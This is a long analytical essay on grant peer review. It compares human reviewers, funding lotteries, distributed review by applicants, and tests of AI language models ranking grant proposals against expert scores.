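Penalizing risky grants could be sensible if risky projects tend to turn out badly. But if panels hold them to a higher standard than necessary, the ones that pass should do unusually well, and there was some sign of this. Among renewed grants, patents cited the riskier ones more often on all four measures, although one result reversed after Azoulay and Greenblatt adjusted for earlier productivity. The penalty also tended to be larger for new investigators. These are associations, and a grant could go unrenewed because its holder never applied.

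Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty separately and found that it was associated with a higher chance of renewal. This seems to contradict the medical-school experiment, but reviewers of a renewal can see what the earlier grant produced, while the medical-school reviewers saw only an anonymous idea. Evidence from journals fits this explanation. A study described by the University of Michigan School of Information found no bias against novel manuscripts, though its co-author Teplitskiy cautioned that new ideas may still suffer at earlier stages, when they are less certain to work. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites studies of the ERC and a Swiss programme in which risky or novel research lowered an applicant's chances. A penalty for novelty is therefore most plausible for unproven ideas from people without a long record.

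Some funders have tried to counter this caution with a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer rescue a proposal the others would reject. In an indirect test using Wang's rejected papers, picking papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did no better than a lottery. Among 698 pairs of papers with the same average score, having one reviewer who thought the paper good enough to accept made almost no difference to citations. This weakens the worry that averaging split scores throws away valuable information about typical papers, but supporters of golden tickets are hoping for rare breakthroughs, which average citations could easily miss.

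### What would an AI ranking have to match?

Human reviewers can reject proposals with serious flaws, pick out some of the exceptional ones, and raise the average output of a large set of grants, but they can't reliably rank the good proposals near the funding line. According to Granted's *NIH Wants to Stop Telling You Your Score* (2026), NIH has proposed giving applicants one of three broad bands instead of a score and percentile, while still calculating the numbers internally.

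An AI ranking should predict success at least as well as reviewers do on the same proposals. *Research Funding as a Decision Problem Under Heavy-Tailed Uncertainty* (Sorzano and Pueche-Granados, 2026) found that past performance is a useful but imperfect predictor of future output, so a program could appear accurate using only applicants' CVs. The fair test is therefore to compare applicants with similar records. Among them, an AI score one standard deviation worse should correspond to about 15% fewer citations, as it did with NIH's scores. The AI should also match reviewers who know the topic, because Franzoni's results suggest that the average reviewer is easy to outperform.

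Among applications in the top fifth, an AI reviewer would need an AUC above 0.54 to beat human reviewers. It could do so and still be nearly useless for choosing between two of these applications. It would also need to rate unproven, unusual ideas no more harshly than people do, unless its developers could show that those ideas do turn out worse.

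## What do lotteries and review by fellow applicants achieve?

If reviewers can't reliably rank the good proposals, a funder can draw lots among them instead. Some funders now do this with proposals that experts have judged good enough, a method known as partial randomisation. Others keep the ranking but get many more reviewers by having applicants assess one another's proposals, a method known as distributed peer review. A funder with too many proposals could use either method instead of an AI reviewer.

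### How does a partial lottery work?

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, uses a simple lottery for its Small Research Grants, which are worth up to £10,000 over up to two years. Its Fellows check each application against a quality threshold, which about 60% pass, and the Academy then picks the winners at random from those. In the 2025–26 round, it made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19%. If 60% passed in that round, each application in the draw had about a one-in-three chance, whether it was outstanding or had barely passed.

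Other funders choose only some of their grants by lottery. The Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), part of UKRI, funds its top-rated proposals outright and draws lots among those in the next band. In one scheme, the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, had a jury choose the best 15 to 20 proposals, then drew the same number by lot from all eligible applications, including the jury's choices.

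The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) uses lots only for proposals it can't tell apart. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, set out the method. A statistical model corrects panel members' votes for how strict each member is, then calculates an expected rank for each proposal:

expected rank of A = 1 + the sum, over every other proposal, of the probability that it is at least as good as A

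A proposal that is certainly the best has an expected rank of 1. The model also gives each proposal a 50% credible interval, a range with an even chance of containing its true rank. The last proposal the budget can cover sets a provisional funding line, and proposals whose intervals cross that line enter a lottery. Heyard and colleagues call the 50% figure a political choice, made to keep the lotteries small. A 95% interval would be wider, so more proposals would enter the lottery.

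CultureBase's *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* (2024), which the SNSF commissioned, found that on average only 6% of submitted proposals entered a lottery, though some panel members thought the share was 25–33%. Of the proposals that the Swiss method funded outright, 99.8% would also have been funded on a simple average of the votes.

### Who applied, and who was picked?

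The British Academy began its trial in 2022 and has extended it to 2028. According to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), the pool of applicants grew by about 70% and its make-up changed.

| Applicants' background | Share of applications before | Share of awards before | Share of applications after | Share of awards after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
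| Asian or Asian British | 13% | 11% | 19% | 17% |
| Black or Black British | 3% | 2% | 4% | 3% |

Most of the change in who won came from a change in who applied. Before the lottery, Asian researchers' share of awards was 0.85 times their share of applications. At that ratio, their 19% of applications would have given them about 16% of awards. So about five points of the six-point rise in their share of awards came from more of them applying. The other point came from a better chance of winning, though rounding alone could account for it. The draw gives everyone in it the same chance, so the remaining gap between their shares of applications and awards must have come from the threshold stage or from luck.

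The Academy also reports that the share of awards going to researchers who work independently or are based outside Oxford, Cambridge and London rose from 85% to 87%, with no change in applications. If this means their share of applications stayed the same, the increase came from which applicants were selected, but it is small enough to be chance.

In *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change …*, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025) estimate that the switch brought in about 500 extra applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. Applications might have grown even without a lottery, so they used two of the Academy's fellowship schemes for comparison. This comparison can't show whether people applied because they expected fairer treatment, expected to spend less time on the form, or had read about the trial.

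One of the Academy's aims was to reduce the work of assessing applications. With 70% more applications, assessors save time overall only if each one takes at least 41% less time to assess than before.

NERC's *Analysis of the influence of the partial randomisation intervention* (2025) compared four funding rounds that used a lottery with four earlier rounds that did not. Male, white and non-disabled applicants had higher success rates in both periods. The gaps were smaller with the lottery, but the change was not statistically significant and was partly due to luck. The gap between white applicants and those of other ethnicities was about 9 percentage points, but would have been about 12 with a typical draw. NERC also simulated a draw among all fundable proposals and found that even this would have done little to close the gaps, because most of the difference arises when reviewers decide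 which proposals are fundable.

### What does winning a grant do for a researcher?

Funded researchers usually publish more than rejected ones, but they may have been more productive to begin with. A lottery removes this problem because only chance decides who wins. In 2013 the Health Research Council of New Zealand began awarding some grants at random among applicants whom reviewers had shortlisted. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 of these applicants for an average of 3.8 years.

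Winners published at 0.95 times the rate of losers, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.67 to 1.39. The ratio for citations was 1.06 (0.79 to 1.43). The trial found no clear effect of funding, but it could not rule out that a grant raises output by a third or lowers it by a quarter. It is weak evidence against effects as large as the 44% increase in publications estimated for German psychology, although the grants and fields were different.

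One of the trial's researchers wrote on the blog Median Watch that the trial was smaller than the team had hoped and that repeat applications complicated it. An applicant who loses one draw and wins the next belongs partly to both groups, which makes any effect harder to detect.

Judging by the width of the interval, a trial would need roughly 2,600 researchers, about 30 times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise in publications. The British Academy might be able to reach that number. It awarded 456 Small Research Grants in 2025–26, according to its *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements 2025-2026* (2026), and each draw also produces a comparison group of losers who passed the same threshold. The report gives an average of 2.5 publications per award, but this is little evidence of the money's effect without a matching figure for the losers. A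 funder could similarly use draws to audit an AI ranking.

### How much merit does a lottery give up?

Suppose each proposal has a true merit and a review score, both measured in standard deviations from the average. If the correlation between them, the score's predictive validity, is r, then a proposal that scores one standard deviation above average has an expected merit r standard deviations above average. The winners' average merit is therefore r times their average score. If scores follow a normal distribution and the funder picks the top fraction p, that average score is

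i = φ(z) / p

where z is the cutoff score and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at that point. Statisticians call i the selection intensity, so

expected gain in merit = validity × selection intensity

Winners of a lottery among all applicants have average merit, so a ranking's gain is measured from that average. If the top 20% of applicants win, the cutoff z is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean score, the normal density φ(z) is 0.28, and the winners' average score i is 0.28/0.2 = 1.40 standard deviations above the mean. With a validity (the correlation between score and merit) of 0.3, the ranking gains 0.3 × 1.40 = 0.42 standard deviations of merit, which moves the average winner from the 50th percentile of merit to about the 66th.

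| Share funded | Selection intensity | Gain at validity 0.1 | Gain at validity 0.3 | Gain at validity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 5% | 2.06 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 1.03 |

A partial lottery keeps some of this gain. If 60% of applications pass a threshold and the funder draws the winners from them at random, the selection intensity is that of the top 60%, or 0.64. At a validity of 0.3, the gain is 0.19, a little under half the gain from a full ranking. The Swiss approach loses almost none of the gain. If a funder accepts the top 17% outright and funds half of the next 6% by lot, the gain is 0.418 instead of 0.420.

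The formula also implies that, with 20% of applications funded, an AI ranking would need a validity of only 0.14 to match a threshold and draw run by experts whose scores have a validity of 0.3.

Nobody knows the validity of review scores, because people can observe merit only through stand-ins such as citations. Validity can't exceed the square root of reliability, so with three reviewers it is at most about 0.65 at the ESRC and 0.45 in the 412-scientist NIH experiment. The actual figure will be lower if reviewers share mistaken preferences.

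Review scores can be useful even if they predict outcomes very weakly. If the correlation of about 0.09 between NIH scores and citations held for all applications, choosing the top 20% instead of choosing at random would gain about 0.13 standard deviations, or about 70 citations per grant on an average of 291.

### The case against lotteries

The most obvious objection to a lottery is that it discards expert judgement. A draw among all acceptable proposals can lose half the benefit of ranking, while a Swiss tie-break loses almost none. But tie-breaks also save reviewers little time and do little to change who wins, so a funder can't get large benefits from a lottery without giving up some expert judgement.

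In *Metascience comes of age*, Coe asks why, if a difference of 0.2 marks between two proposals is too small to matter, the same isn't true of one mark, or ten. The amount by which reviewers disagree gives a scale for judging such gaps. At the Research Council of Norway, chance alone separates equally good proposals by about 0.6 points on average, so a gap of 0.2 means very little and a gap of two points means a lot. A funder still has to choose how much doubt justifies drawing lots, as the SNSF did with its 50% intervals.

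Lotteries can also look irresponsible. In *Funding by Lottery*, Barnett (2016) thought that few agencies had tried them because staff and politicians find them unpalatable. A minority of Swiss panel members told CultureBase that leaving a decision to luck abdicated responsibility. Most of the Swiss researchers it consulted nevertheless supported drawing lots at the funding line if this was done well, and one panel member said that without lots "you are really going to invent arguments to reject". *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* surveyed applicants in New Zealand, and *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* reports that most of them agreed with random selection, although people who apply to a lottery scheme may like lotteries more than their colleagues do.

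Supporters reply that luck already decides many cases. Fang and Casadevall described the existing system as "in essence a lottery without the benefits of being random". Luck near the funding line can have lasting effects. Williams, in *Study: Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding*, describes research on applicants who narrowly missed an early-career award. Over the next eight years, they won half as much grant money as those who had narrowly succeeded, partly because they applied less often. Some applicants would still lose in a lottery, but they would know that their proposals had been good enough and might be more willing to apply again.

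A lottery also weakens the incentive to improve a proposal. Once an application is safely above the British Academy's threshold, further work on it does not raise its chances. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* counts this as an advantage, because applicants may spend less time on applications. Spending less time polishing sentences is an advantage, but planning an experiment carefully can improve the research itself. People can also submit more applications when each one takes less work, and AI tools will increase the number further unless funders limit how many each person can send.

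The UK Metascience Unit, which studies research funding for the UK government and UKRI, concluded in *A year in metascience* (2025) that evidence from simulations and trials does not yet show partial randomisation to be highly effective. It was more enthusiastic about distributed peer review.

### Applicants as reviewers

Every year about 1,600 teams apply for time on ALMA, an array of radio telescopes in Chile. Until 2019, panels of six to eight astronomers ranked the proposals, and each astronomer read about 100. The observatory moved most proposals to distributed review in 2021 and nearly all in 2022. Each team now names one member to rank ten other proposals without knowing who wrote them. If that person doesn't, the observatory rejects the team's own proposal. Reviewers can then read each other's anonymous comments and change their rankings, though they rarely do. The ten rankings of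 each proposal determine its place in the final list.

*Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) compared review by applicants with the old panels, using more than 160,000 reviews. Two applicants who had ranked the same pair of proposals agreed on which was better 56–57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Panel members agreed no more often before their meetings. After discussion their agreement rose to 63–71%, but as the mock NIH panels showed, members of one panel can converge without moving closer to another panel's judgement.

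If scores are roughly normally distributed, agreement of 56–57% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 between two reviewers, the same as at the ESRC. Applicants therefore seem to be about as reliable as conventional reviewers, but there are more of them. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average score from ten applicants has a reliability of about 0.71, compared with 0.64 for a panel of seven before discussion. In UKRI's trial of distributed review, the Metascience Unit found that reliability rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine, close to the 0.67 that the formula predicts. Conventional review could not supply ten reports for every proposal, but under distributed review the number of reviewers grows with the number of applications.

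Individual rankings still vary widely. About 26% of ALMA proposals received both the best and the worst possible rank, compared with about 41% if reviewers had ranked at random. In another check, reviewers who saw neither the rankings nor the commenters' identities rated 54% of comments as high quality, 36% as adequate and 10% as low quality. Students' reviews did as well as those of senior astronomers. But if each team receives ten reviews, about 65% of teams can expect at least one low-quality review.

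ALMA introduced distributed review without a controlled experiment and began hiding applicants' identities at the same time. Carpenter and Corvillón think anonymity is the more likely reason its most experienced applicants lost some of their advantage. They have no data on whether the selected observations led to better science.

The Volkswagen Foundation compared review by fellow applicants with panel review more directly, by running both on the same 140 or so proposals in a humanities call. According to RoRI's *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes*, eight in ten of the proposals that applicants chose for funding also reached the final stage of the panel's review. The average reviewer spent about 60% less time reading than under the panel system, yet each proposal got at least three times as much attention. Distributed review thus spreads the work over more people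 but increases the total amount of work.

In UKRI's trial, review by fellow applicants cut the time to a decision by 53–65%, or about three months, compared with UKRI's typical calls. The trial covered a single funding call, but the government plans to extend the method to all of UKRI's research councils, according to RoRI's *UK Government boosts investment in metascience*. Having to review may also discourage speculative applications, since each team that applies to ALMA must review ten other proposals, while entrants to the British Academy's lottery don't have to review any.

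### Can applicants gain by marking down their rivals?

Applicants compete with the people they review, so they have a motive to rank strong proposals low. Many researchers are wary of review by fellow applicants. In a survey that Coe reports, 66.2% of respondents disagreed that it would find appropriate reviewers for their application.

In a large call, a dishonest reviewer has little to gain. An ALMA reviewer sees ten proposals out of about 1,600. Even if all ten fell below the reviewer's own proposal, it would rise only ten places, which would matter only if it was just short of the cutoff. The reviewer also has to rank the ten, so pushing one down means moving others up. In a call with 20 applicants, ten proposals would be half of the total, and the temptation to cheat would be much greater.

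The victim can lose more than the cheat gains. Moving a proposal from first to last in one of its ten rankings worsens its average rank by 0.9. The average would vary by about that much between two sets of ten honest reviewers, so a borderline proposal could easily lose its telescope time.

Carpenter and Corvillón did not test directly whether applicants ranked proposals strategically. If many had, they should have agreed with each other less than the old panel members did before discussion, but the two groups agreed about equally. Occasional cheating would not show up in the average level of agreement.

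Funders can remove most of the motive to mark down rivals by splitting applicants into two groups with separate budgets and having each group review the other. They could also reward reviewers whose rankings match the consensus, but that would penalise an honest reviewer who spots a flaw or a promising idea that the others missed.

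## How closely do AI rankings of grant proposals match those of experts?

In a test on 2,267 British grant applications, the best AI model agreed with human reviewers slightly less than the reviewers agreed with each other. Yusuf and six co-authors, led by Mike Thelwall of the University of Sheffield, ran the test on four UKRI calls from 2023, for which they had the original scores from reviewers and panel members. Two calls came from the ESRC and two from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). Applicants could propose any topic in the council's field.

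### The UK test

Grant applications are confidential, so UKRI let the team work only inside a secure computer system with no internet connection. That ruled out commercial models such as ChatGPT, which run on their owners' servers. The team instead used six small or medium-sized open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Four were different sizes of Google's Gemma 3. The other two, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3, are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

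The instructions came from UKRI's published guidance for applicants and reviewers, including its scale from 1 (poor) to 6 (exceptional). The team wrote a long and a short version of them and combined each with five slightly different wordings of the request, so each Gemma model could score a proposal ten times. The reasoning models, which ran slowly, used only the long version. The team then averaged each model's scores for each proposal and compared the resulting ranking with the experts'.

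The largest Gemma model, Gemma 3 27B, did best, with a mean rank correlation of 0.26 between its ranking and the reviewers' average scores. The correlation between two reviewers of the same proposal was 0.24, but this comparison favors the model, because an average of several reviewers' scores is less noisy than one reviewer's score and so easier to match. The table shows the fairer comparison, with single experts.

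| Call | Proposals | AI and one reviewer | Two reviewers | AI and one panel member | Two panel members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPSRC 1 | 524 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| EPSRC 2 | 709 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| ESRC 1 | 282 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| ESRC 2 | 752 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Mean | | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

The gap is much wider for panel members, who scored the shortlisted proposals before their meeting. However, they had already seen the reviewers' scores and comments, which the AI models had not. Sharing that information will have pushed panel members towards the same view. The shortlist also left out the proposals that reviewers had rated lowest, which narrows the range of quality and makes any ranking harder to match.

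To make the correlations easier to interpret, Yusuf and colleagues also calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on pairs of proposals. If two rankings agree on a share p of all pairs and disagree on the rest, then

tau = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so p = (1 + tau) / 2

Tau between Gemma 3 27B's ranking and the reviewers' average ranged from 0.15 to 0.22, depending on the call. The model would therefore agree with the reviewers about which of two proposals is better 57–61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A human reviewer would not do much better. If any two reviewers correlate at 0.24, a fourth reviewer would correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other three, and so agree with it on about 61% of pairs.

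### Why only the order counts

The AI scores themselves were of little use because they were higher than the reviewers' scores and hardly varied. Reviewers gave average scores between 4.1 and 4.4 in the four calls, while Gemma 3 27B averaged between 4.6 and 4.9. The standard deviation of Gemma's scores was about 0.3 points, compared with more than 0.8 for the reviewers. Li, Zhao and Sun (2026) found the same pattern when they gave 12 biotechnology proposals to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Plus. On a scale from 1 to 4, the models' scores clustered between 3.2 and 3.8, while human reviewers averaged 2.5.

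Thelwall's earlier work on journal articles showed that models tend to give articles the same high score without following the descriptions of each point on the scale. The reason is uncertain. Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which may lead them to score generously. A model that reads one proposal at a time also has no weaker or stronger ones to compare it with.

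A funder can correct for a model's generous scoring by subtracting a constant and stretching the scale, neither of which changes the order of the proposals, so Yusuf and colleagues judged the models only on their rankings. Measuring how far AI scores fall from human ones can be badly misleading, because a model can get close to most human scores by giving nearly every proposal a 4 out of 5. *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human scores for 70 one-page proposals by student teams. One model, Qwen 2.5 72B, missed the human average by 0.58 points on a five-point scale, almost the same as individual human reviewers did (0.57), but its ranking of the proposals on the same question had a correlation of only 0.07 with the human ranking.

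Averaging helps because a language model generates words partly at random and may score the same text differently each time. If it scores a proposal 4 in four runs and 5 in another, the average of 4.2 is more informative than a single score of 4. Rewording the request between runs varies the scores further. Additional runs soon help less, though, because the model has the same blind spots in every run. With Gemma 3 27B, averaging five runs gave a correlation of 0.24, and averaging ten gave 0.26.

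### Correcting for noise in the human scores

Reviewers' average scores depend partly on which reviewers a proposal happened to get, and no AI reviewer can predict that. A standard correction estimates what the correlation would be if the human scores had no such noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the human average)

For three reviewers whose scores correlate at 0.24, the Spearman–Brown formula gives their average score a reliability of 3 × 0.24 / (1 + 2 × 0.24) = 0.49. This is close to the range of 0.50 to 0.65 that Hesselberg and colleagues found for average scores at the four Norwegian funders. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.26 by the square root of this reliability gives a corrected correlation of 0.26 / 0.70 = 0.37. Correcting the correlation with single reviewers gives nearly the same answer, 0.19 / √0.24 = 0.39.

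The corrected figure estimates how well the AI reviewer matches the consensus, the average score that a very large number of similar reviewers would give. A single human reviewer correlates with that consensus at √0.24, or 0.49. So Gemma 3 27B matched the consensus less well than a human reviewer would, but the gap is smaller than it might appear from the raw figure of 0.26.

The correction depends on the number of reviewers per proposal, which was usually between two and six in the UK data. The corrected figure would be 0.42 if every proposal had two reviewers and 0.32 if every proposal had six. The formula also assumes that reviewers' errors are independent. If most reviewers overrate applicants from famous universities, that bias becomes part of the consensus, and an AI reviewer scores higher if it shares the bias. The formula was designed for ordinary correlations, so applying it to rank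 correlations is an approximation.

### What could a funder do with such a ranking?

Yusuf and colleagues suggest that AI might replace one of the reviewers. The table shows the estimated loss in accuracy, based on a correlation of 0.24 between reviewers and 0.37 between the AI reviewer and the consensus. The estimates assume that the AI's errors are unrelated to the reviewers' and that every score gets equal weight.

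| Who scores the proposal | Correlation with the consensus |
|---|---|
| AI reviewer alone | 0.37 |
| One person | 0.49 |
| Two people | 0.62 |
| Two people and the AI reviewer | 0.66 |
| Three people | 0.70 |
| Three people and the AI reviewer | 0.72 |

Replacing the third person with AI would make up about half of the accuracy lost by dropping that person. The funder would have to rescale the AI scores first. Because they vary so little, adding them to the average as they stand would give the AI reviewer only about a third of a person's influence. The team also plans to simulate AI scores within a full review process and study their effect on equality and diversity, according to the University of Sheffield's *Can Large Language Models support research grant peer review?*

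Another suggestion is to let AI pick out the weakest proposals for quick rejection. If scores follow a normal distribution and a funder had rejected the 227 of 2,267 proposals that Gemma 3 27B ranked lowest, about 20 of them would have been in the top fifth by reviewers' ratings. Rejecting 227 at random would have included about 45 from the top fifth. Reviewers' ratings are partly luck, however, and only about 13 of the 227 ranked lowest by the AI would have been in the top fifth on the consensus. To save those, a funder would need people to check the AI's rejections.

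AI might also replace random selection at funders that now use it. By the selection formula used for lotteries, if a funder supports 20% of proposals, ranking them by AI alone would gain 0.37 × 1.40 = 0.52 standard deviations of merit over a pure lottery. Ranking them all by the scores of three reviewers would gain 0.98. Using three reviewers only to set a quality threshold that 60% of proposals pass, then drawing at random from those, would gain 0.45. The AI ranking would therefore do slightly better than the threshold and draw, without using any of the reviewers' time. But "merit" here means only what reviewers would approve of, and applicants could tailor their proposals to the AI, which they can't do with a lottery.

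### Swedish fellowships and an Indian funding call

Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, tested six open-weight models on 142 medical fellowship applications from 1994, which were available because Swedish law gives the public access to official documents. They scanned the printed pages, had Gemma 3 27B translate the Swedish ones into English, and checked the results by hand. Each model then scored the research question, the methods and the applicant's competence five times.

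Gemma 3 27B again had the highest correlation with the experts, 0.33 when it read only the title and summary and 0.24 when it read the full text. The average for all models was 0.22. For 26 proposals that two panels had scored, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.81). If we take 0.62 as the reliability of the human scores, the noise correction raises Gemma's correlations to about 0.42 for summaries and 0.30 for full texts. The UK figure of 0.37 lies between them.

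A model that does as well from a summary as from the whole proposal is probably not checking whether the plan would work. Sandström and Thelwall call the scores "pattern-based guesses". A model might, for example, recognise topics and methods that reviewers in a field tend to like. The models' scores agreed more with one another (0.34) than with the experts' scores, which suggests that the models judge proposals in some of the same ways. A second model therefore adds less than a second independent reviewer, although averaging several models' scores seemed to help a little.

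Sandström and Thelwall suggest using AI to break ties between proposals with similar scores, but the UK results make this less appealing. Among shortlisted proposals, Gemma 3 27B's scores had a correlation of only 0.17 with the panel members' average, which means it would pick the proposal they preferred from a pair about 55% of the time. It would probably do worse near the funding line, because the proposals there are even more alike.

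In India, a list of keywords reproduced a committee's screening decisions better than a language model did. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) studied 959 proposals to a national programme that preferred policy research to technology research. The committee had sent 323 of them to expert review and rejected the rest. The researchers tried to reproduce these decisions from the proposals' stated objectives, once by matching hand-picked keywords and once by asking a language model whether the objectives fitted the call.

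| | Keywords | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's choices kept | 255 of 323 (79%) | 148 of 323 (46%) |
| Committee's choices wrongly rejected | 68 | 175 |
| Other proposals wrongly kept | 115 | 96 |
| Decisions that matched the committee's | 81% | 72% |

The language model agreed with the committee on 72% of proposals, which is poor given that rejecting every proposal would have achieved 66% agreement. Nagarajappa and colleagues argue that overall accuracy is the wrong measure for triage. Reviewers can still turn down a weak proposal that gets through, but nobody looks again at a good one that the software has rejected.

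The language model kept fewer proposals than the keywords did (244 against 370), but that can't explain the whole difference in their results. About 61% of the proposals the model kept were the committee's choices. If it had kept 126 more with the same success rate, it would have found about 77 more of the committee's choices, bringing its total to 70% of them. The success rate would probably have fallen, though, because the model would have rated the added proposals less suitable.

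The task was to decide whether a proposal fitted the call's theme, which keywords can do quite well, so these results don't show that keywords are better than language models at judging research. Nagarajappa and colleagues don't name the language model, and they combined it with fixed rules that excluded any proposal containing certain phrases, so the rules may have caused some of the wrong rejections. They also don't describe testing the keyword list on a separate set of proposals. If they adjusted the list after seeing the committee's decisions, it would do less well on a new call. The study still gives funders a good reason to try a simple method before paying for a complicated one.

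Agreement can be much higher for more specialised requests. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) reports correlations between 0.2 and 0.8 for proposals to use neutron beams.

### A tournament between proposals

Stanford Impact Labs, which funds research on social problems, avoided the bunching of scores by using AI to compare proposals in pairs instead of scoring them. Its *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a system in which several AI programs first analyse each proposal and search the literature. Another program then compares two proposals and picks the stronger one. The organisation receives over 70 short applications a year and ran more than a thousand of these comparisons.

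It turned the results into a ranking with the Elo system, which chess uses to rate players. All proposals start with the same rating. Before a contest between A and B, the system calculates A's expected chance of winning:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Afterwards A's rating changes by K × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant that sets how large the changes are. Beating a highly rated proposal therefore earns more points than beating a low-rated one. The method needs many comparisons, since 70 proposals make 2,415 possible pairs. So many comparisons would exhaust human reviewers, but the AI system finished the whole ranking in two days for about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual first round.

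The organisation then tested the system on more than 200 past applications from four years. AI did as well as the generalist reviewers who normally draw up the shortlist at identifying the proposals that eventually won funding. The test favoured the generalists, because only proposals they had shortlisted could win.

There are also reasons to doubt the result. Stanford Impact Labs gives no correlations or counts, and if it funded only a few proposals a year, "on par" could hide a large difference. The AI system searched for literature on projects that might already have won their grants, so it could have found an announcement or a resulting paper, and Stanford Impact Labs describes no safeguard against this. A test on new applications would avoid the problem, and the organisation did run the system alongside its 2025–26 round. Decision-makers read the AI reports shortly before settling the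 shortlist and found points about borderline proposals that the reviewers had missed. This is evidence that the reports were useful, but not that the ranking was right.

### Would stronger models do better?

The UK test probably underestimates what AI can do. UKRI supplied only the sections of each application that set out the project's vision and approach. The models still had to apply criteria on the team, the budget and research ethics, with almost no information about them, while the human reviewers had all of this information. An AI reviewer that also saw applicants' records might match human reviewers more closely, even if it did so only by counting publications.

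Stronger models are rarely tested on real proposals because few proposals are available. *FundingClaw* (Liu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that applications are confidential in most countries and that no public collection exists. The 12 proposals that Li and colleagues gave to GPT-5 were their own.

Chen and colleagues used student proposals, which are easier to obtain. Human reviewers and four models scored the 70 proposals and ranked those that addressed the same question.

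| | Rank correlation with the human average | Chose the same best proposal |
|---|---|---|
| One human reviewer | 0.61 | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.48 | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.39 | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.25 | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.07 | 30% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that AI still falls short of human reviewers, but their comparison favours the humans. They compared each person's ranking with an average that included that ranking. If three people scored every proposal at random, each one's scores would still correlate at about 0.58 with the average of all three. For the scores that people gave before ranking, the human figure was also 0.58, compared with 0.46 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model on that measure. A fair test would compare each reviewer with the average of the others, and the models might then match or beat the people.

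Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model tested, matched human rankings less closely than the older GPT-4.1 did, but the difference could easily be chance because there were only three or four proposals per question on average. The models agreed with people most on clarity and detail, and generally less on novelty and feasibility, which matter more for choosing research. *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* reports a similar weakness on subjective criteria for ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose ratings of 160 conference abstracts showed moderate overall agreement with those of human experts.

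Recent models have done very well at reviewing finished papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed individual comments from reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They found GPT-5.2's comments wrong more often than the top-rated human reviewer's, but more significant and better supported, and on balance rated them higher. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better on every measure they could construct, even against reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors considered unusually good.

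These results make it likely that current models would read a proposal more carefully than Gemma 3 27B did, but they don't show how well the models would rank proposals. A reviewer can list all the right weaknesses and still be unsure how much each should count, and Pier found that NIH reviewers differed on this. Reviewers of a proposal also have to judge work that nobody has done yet, without the results they could check in a paper.

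The use of language models in US grant applications has also risen sharply since 2023, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals*. AI-assisted proposals tend to resemble earlier funded work, so an AI reviewer that could sort proposals from 1994 or 2023 may be less able to distinguish between those from 2026.

### Is matching experts the right aim?

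Low agreement with experts can mean that an AI reviewer is worse than they are or that it has detected something they missed, and the correlation alone isn't enough to tell which. Among funded NIH grants, for example, review scores had a correlation of only about 0.09 with later citations. A model that predicted those citations perfectly would therefore also have a correlation of only about 0.09 with the reviewers, well below the 0.26 that Gemma 3 27B achieved in the UK.

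High agreement with experts can also be undesirable. In *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (2026), Trattner and LaRosa of the University of Bergen worry that panels reward projects for being ready to start. They imagine a proposal to study how AI-driven news systems serve speakers of a small language. It has no dataset and no partner in the news industry, so a panel could reasonably prefer a project that already has data and preliminary results on an English-language system. If panels keep deciding this way, the small language stays poorly studied because it was poorly studied before. An AI reviewer that matched such panels perfectly would continue the pattern.

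Yusuf and colleagues accept that nobody knows how good reviewers are at choosing research, but defend expert opinion as the best standard available. Judging proposals by their results would be unfair to a sound vaccine project that failed because of unforeseeable side effects. Experts also consider things that a score for one proposal leaves out, such as whether a field needs more young researchers or whether a new virus has made a topic urgent. These are partly decisions about what research is for, so a funder may reasonably want them to reflect the judgement of people in the field, even if a program could predict citations better.

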